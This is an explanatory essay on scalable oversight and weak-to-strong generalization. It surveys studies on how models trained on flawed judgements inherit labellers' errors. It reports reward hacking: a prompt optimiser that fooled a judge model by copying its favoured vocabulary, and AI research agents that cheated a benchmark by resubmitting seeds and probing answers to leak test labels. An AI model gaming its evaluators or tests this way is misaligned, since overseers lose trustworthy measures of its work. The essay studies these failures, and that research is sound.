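More recent evidence shows the same problem in methods that don't change a model's weights. Wahi describes a deployed system in which an automatic process revised the model's instructions to score better with a judge model. One revision raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting vocabulary the judge tended to accept. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

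### How supervised training inherits the same mistakes

Wen and colleagues didn't train a score-conditioned model. But by Bayes' rule, if people approve of convincing mistakes, a model that fits their judgements perfectly will produce such mistakes more often when asked for a high score. Better training would make it reproduce the errors in those judgements more closely.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a quarter are wrong but supported by believable invented evidence, and a quarter are wrong and contradict themselves. Evaluators approve 70 per cent of the correct answers, 80 per cent of those with invented evidence and 20 per cent of the contradictory ones. The table shows the result of asking the model for approved answers, where *w* is the guidance strength introduced earlier.

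| | Imitation | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers people approve | 60% | 69% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 58% | 59% | 51% | 34% |

Plain conditioning (w = 1) helps because people reject most of the contradictory answers, but it also makes wrong answers harder to catch. Evaluators approved half of the wrong answers before conditioning and would approve 68 per cent of them after it. Wen and colleagues measured a change in the same direction, but this one involves no reinforcement learning. At higher strengths, answers with invented evidence displace the correct ones while approval continues to rise. RLHF with the equivalent reward and KL penalty would give the same figures.

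RLHF trains on new samples, so it can also find misleading arguments that no one in the original data wrote. A score-conditioned model trained once on a fixed dataset doesn't search for new arguments, so its mistakes are limited to kinds it has seen or can extrapolate. That advantage shrinks if the developer repeatedly retrains the model on its own outputs, scored by the same judges, because each round adds to the training data any new mistakes the judges approved.

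## Labels from judges weaker than the model

Labellers who know no tenancy law give the flatmate summary a 7 whether or not it mentions the joint lease. A model trained on their grades might learn what they were trying to reward, which is a summary with the facts the woman needs for her decision. If its original training text also taught it what a joint lease implies, it would mention the lease. Or the model might learn to predict the labellers' grades and treat the lease as unimportant, as they did.

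A model trained on labellers' grades can learn what makes an output good, or it can learn to predict the grades the labellers would give. Both fit the data equally well where the labellers are right, but only the second fits their predictable mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training therefore produces a model that copies the labellers, including those mistakes. A model can do better than its labellers if their mistakes can't be predicted from the text, or if training stops before the model has learned the predictable ones.

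### Beating the sources by averaging out their mistakes

Unpredictable mistakes are the simpler case, and a model can overcome them without any scores. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game, move by move, without being given a board, the rules or any ratings.

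A perfect imitator only matches the players' average result, so it can't beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues changed this by lowering the sampling temperature τ. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move, which is in effect the winner of a vote among the players.

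In the table's middle column, 40 per cent of players find the good move and the rest split equally between two blunders. In the last column, the other 60 per cent all make the same blunder.

| Temperature | Good move, different blunders | Good move, same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. These ratings come from 300 games per model against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the move Stockfish rated best 30 per cent of the time at the lowest temperature and 23 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.

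The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players' mistakes would then be more alike, and voting would remove fewer of them. The researchers found that moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and three datasets can't establish the cause.

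In these cases, supervised learning did beat its best source. But the model may do so just by avoiding each person's occasional blunders, while playing only moves that a human would have played. The researchers wrote that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't. The method would help with the flatmate summaries if each writer forgot a different detail, but if nearly all of them overlooked the lease, a low temperature would make the model omit it even more often.

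### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Shared mistakes are harder to study, because researchers need to know right answers that the labellers don't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI solved this by using a small model in place of the human labellers. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do.

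Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. Suppose a small model picks the better of two summaries 60 per cent of the time. A large model trained on its choices is right 66 per cent of the time, and the same large model trained on correct choices is right 80 per cent of the time. The student recovers 6 points of the 20-point gap between the small model and the ceiling, so its PGR is 30 per cent. A student that copied the small model exactly would have a PGR of zero.

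Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4. The largest took millions of times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested them on 22 language tasks with two possible answers, including questions about ethics and common sense, as well as on chess puzzles and reward modelling with comparisons of chatbot responses.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Most successful remedy |
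|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without the preferences |

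The students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is direct evidence that a model can judge better than the source of its labels. They did so even though the supervisors were small models, whose errors depend on the question and are often systematic rather than random.

The evidence is weakest on reward modelling, where Steiner most needs it. This is the closest of the three tasks to learning "goodness", since its labels record which response people thought was better, but plain training recovered least on it. First teaching the student to predict the responses raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought it to 30 to 40 per cent, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against the correct labels. They left open why reward modelling was so much harder than the language tasks. One possible reason is that a model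 trained on web text is better at judging whether a sentence is true than at predicting which chatbot response a particular group of workers will prefer.

The experiment also measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. Nobody trained a chatbot against those models, so the experiment doesn't show whether their remaining errors would lead to bad outputs, as small scoring mistakes did in other studies when outputs were selected for high scores.

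### How much the student copies

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time, agreement above 70 per cent means the student is repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found this on all three kinds of task. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen every training example once.

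Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is probably because a large model starts out with a good idea of the correct answer, and brief training on weak labels mainly shows it which question to answer.

Another of their measurements supports this. The researchers used correct labels to train linear probes, which predict the answer from a weighted sum of the model's activations. A probe of the original large model was right 72 per cent of the time on average. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new probe was right 78 per cent of the time. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. So training on flawed labels made the correct answer easier to predict from a weighted sum of the activations, even though the model's own outputs were less accurate than the probe.

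The confidence loss tries to make use of what the student already knows. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the weak label disagrees. A simple version shows how this works:

loss = (1 − α) · error against the weak label + α · error against the student's own answer

Suppose the student leans towards "yes" and the weak label is "no". If both errors are negative log-probabilities, the loss is smallest when the student gives "yes" a probability of α. Training therefore pushes the student all the way to "no" when α is 0, but lets it keep giving "yes" a probability of 75 per cent when α is 0.75.

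With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The student also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the method slightly hurt small students, which is unsurprising, since it reinforces the student's existing predictions. On contested or unfamiliar questions, those predictions may be wrong even when the student is confident.

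Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic about human labellers. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text. The student models in the experiments had no such practice at predicting the small models that labelled their data, so models may be more likely to copy the labeller when the labeller is human. Second, the students' original training text already contained human-level answers to many of the tasks, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. They also found that an image model that had never seen labels before could surpass the weaker model that supervised it, which suggests the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen good answers.

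The warning about copying applies especially to score-conditioning, because asking for a 9 means asking for something the labellers would give a 9. Burns and colleagues' student models chose answers rather than writing text to match a requested score, so their results don't show whether a score-conditioned model would learn to write well or to write what the labellers would score highly.

### Reliable labels, but only for easy problems

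Labellers might also judge easy cases reliably but be unable to judge hard ones. For example, people who know no law can still grade summaries of posts that take no legal knowledge to understand. A developer could use only those grades and hope that the model applies the same standard to the joint lease.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school and university questions, general knowledge and arithmetic, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared a model given easy examples with one given hard examples and one given none, and tested all three on hard questions. Their measure resembles PGR, but its zero point is the strong model without any labels:

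supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

A strong model often beats a weak supervisor before it is trained on the supervisor's labels, so a high PGR does not by itself show that the labels helped. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model scores 75 both before and after training on weak labels, and the ceiling is 80. The PGR is 75 per cent, although the training did not improve the model's score. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could do many of the language tasks well after seeing only five correctly labelled examples, so some of the high PGRs probably reflect how little help those models needed.

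On the stricter measure, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap, and sometimes ten examples in the prompt were enough. The benefit declined as the difference in difficulty grew. For university science questions, American eighth-grade examples (ages 13 to 14) recovered 74 per cent and third-grade examples (ages 8 to 9) recovered 57 per cent.

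Training on easy examples could even work better than training on hard ones when experts make more mistakes on the hard ones. In a test on science questions, the researchers assumed that labels for hard questions were wrong twice as often as labels for easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10 per cent for easy questions and 20 per cent for hard ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did.

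They concluded that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and did not claim to have taught it new skills. They couldn't rule out that the models had already seen the test questions. Also, people knew the answer to every hard question, so the results may not carry over to problems that nobody can label.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, separately studied how models write solutions and how they judge them, using competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on solutions to levels 1 to 3 solved 32.2 per cent of the problems in a test covering all five levels, compared with 35.4 per cent for one trained on solutions to every level.

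They then trained reward models on the easy problems and used them to judge attempts at hard ones. Some of these judges checked each step of a solution as well as the final answer. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5 per cent with a judge and 1,024 attempts at each problem. Models of that size trained on easy problems had reached at most 46.0 per cent by majority vote among 256 attempts, with no judge. The comparison is rough because the numbers of attempts differ, but the researchers also found that the judges helped when the numbers were equal. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning with human supervision only on easy problems outperformed supervised training on the full set.

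The judges probably remained useful because hard problems often consist of steps that resemble those in easy problems. The successful protein and review editors described earlier also went beyond their data in familiar steps. Advice about a lease may not break into such steps, since someone who knows no law could approve every sentence of a summary without noticing that the important one is missing. The "human" solutions in the experiment also came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so the small models were learning from stronger ones even on the easy problems.

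### When theory predicts that a student will win

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a simple account of when weak labels help, building on earlier theory. It applies to linear models and squared error. Divide the teacher's error *e* into a part the student is able to reproduce, *e₁*, and a part it cannot, *e₂*. The student learns the closest thing to the teacher's labels that it can represent, so it inherits only *e₁*:

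teacher's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

Here A is the error the student would make even with correct labels, and ‖e‖² is the average squared size of an error. Subtracting the student's error from the teacher's gives the student's gain, ‖e₂‖² − A. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and A is 2. If the student can reproduce only 1 of the 5, its error is 2 + 1 = 3 and it beats the teacher. If it can reproduce 4, its error is 2 + 4 = 6 and it does worse than the teacher, even though the teacher is just as accurate as before.

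This is discouraging for large language models, which can represent almost any pattern that a labeller follows. If a labeller gives confident summaries higher grades, that habit is easy to learn, so in this theory a capable student inherits it. The theory attributes a student's gains to its inability to learn the labeller's errors, whereas Burns and colleagues' large students gained from what they already knew. Both accounts can hold if training stops before the student reaches the solution the theory describes.

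Other theoretical work finds that more weak labels can be harmful. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student and a teacher that are both simple linear models of the same kind. The student outperforms the teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a certain range, because it learns too little from too few examples and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with random features and finds conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. The paper also finds conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

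A developer can't always tell whether training on a weaker judge's labels will reduce or increase a model's error. Li and Cai constructed two possible worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Training on a particular supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. No method that uses only weak labels and unlabelled examples can tell these worlds apart, however much data it has. A limited number of correct labels can show which world applies, but only if someone is able to provide them.

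### Recent methods, and methods found by AI agents

Later methods try to identify which weak labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. A classifier trained only on school science questions worked to some degree on other subjects and harder problems. *Trust Functions* (2026) also aims to learn when to trust the weak teacher. It reports that students still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the new examples differ from the training data.

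The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred, as in OpenAI's reward-modelling test. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. This roughly confirms, with openly available models, that models learn preferences poorly from weak labels.

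The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97, meaning it performed nearly as well as training on correct labels.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, comes close to Steiner's idea of a dimension of variation. It first searches the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. The search doesn't show which end of the direction is better, so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. The labels can be enough for this even if many are wrong. The method then gives more weight to examples on which the direction and the weak label agree, and trains the model to make the same choice when the two responses swap places.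 The method works only if the model already has a suitable direction, and the task was choosing between existing responses, not writing better ones.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the two best methods transferred to other tasks. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. One of the agents' methods brought no statistically significant improvement in a trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking the larger model for its preferences, and they suspect that it did not draw them out properly.

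The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On code, they ran the programs instead of learning from the supervisor. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but unlimited scoring may still have favoured methods that happened to suit the test set. The transfer to mathematics is better evidence than the 0.97, although the researchers allowed some tuning there too.

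Even an honest search used information that a developer wouldn't have if nobody knew the answers. No correct label entered the student's training, but the training method was chosen using hundreds of hours of scores based on correct labels.

### Cotra's sandwiching test

Cotra's sandwiching proposal deals with this problem by keeping experts away until the end. Non-experts try to train a model as well as the experts could, using any technique, including help from other models, and the experts then grade the results. Burns and colleagues describe their experiment as similar, with a weak model in place of the non-experts.

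A test of Steiner's hypothesis could use people who know no tenancy law as the non-experts. They would grade a large set of answers to questions about leases, and a developer would train a score-conditioned model on the graded answers. Suppose none of those answers scored above 7. The developer would then ask the model for answers at scores of 5, 7 and 9, and both the non-experts and lawyers who had taken no part in the training would grade the results.

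If the non-experts' and lawyers' grades both rose with the requested grade, and the lawyers preferred the answers produced by requesting a 9 to the best in the training data, the model would have learned something about quality that its labellers couldn't see. If only the non-experts' grades rose, it would have learned what appealed to them. If both groups' grades fell, the unfamiliar number would have made the model fail, as high requests did with some of the simulated walkers.

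The lawyers would need to grade other models for comparison. Suppose they gave an average of 5 to the original model when asked for good advice, 6 to the model trained on non-experts' grades and 8 to one trained on lawyers' grades. Training on non-experts' grades would then have produced a third of the improvement that training on lawyers' grades did. Without the original model's score, a developer might credit the non-experts' grades with knowledge that the model would have shown anyway. Training another model by RLHF on the same non-expert judgements would show whether the choice between the two methods matters here, although both models would share the labellers' blind spot.

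The developer would also have to avoid repeating the test until it came out well, because every adjustment made after seeing the lawyers' grades would let some of their knowledge into the process. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times, and held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit this effect. A sandwiching test could likewise hold out some legal questions and a second group of lawyers.

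Law is a good field for this test because lawyers largely agree on what a joint lease means. On moral questions where people disagree without anyone being mistaken, the developer would first have to decide who counts as an expert. Even in law, success would show only that non-experts had trained a model to a standard that lawyers can recognise. If its advice were better than any lawyer's, lawyers might mark some of the improvements as errors, so the developer would need other evidence, such as how the tenants' disputes turned out.
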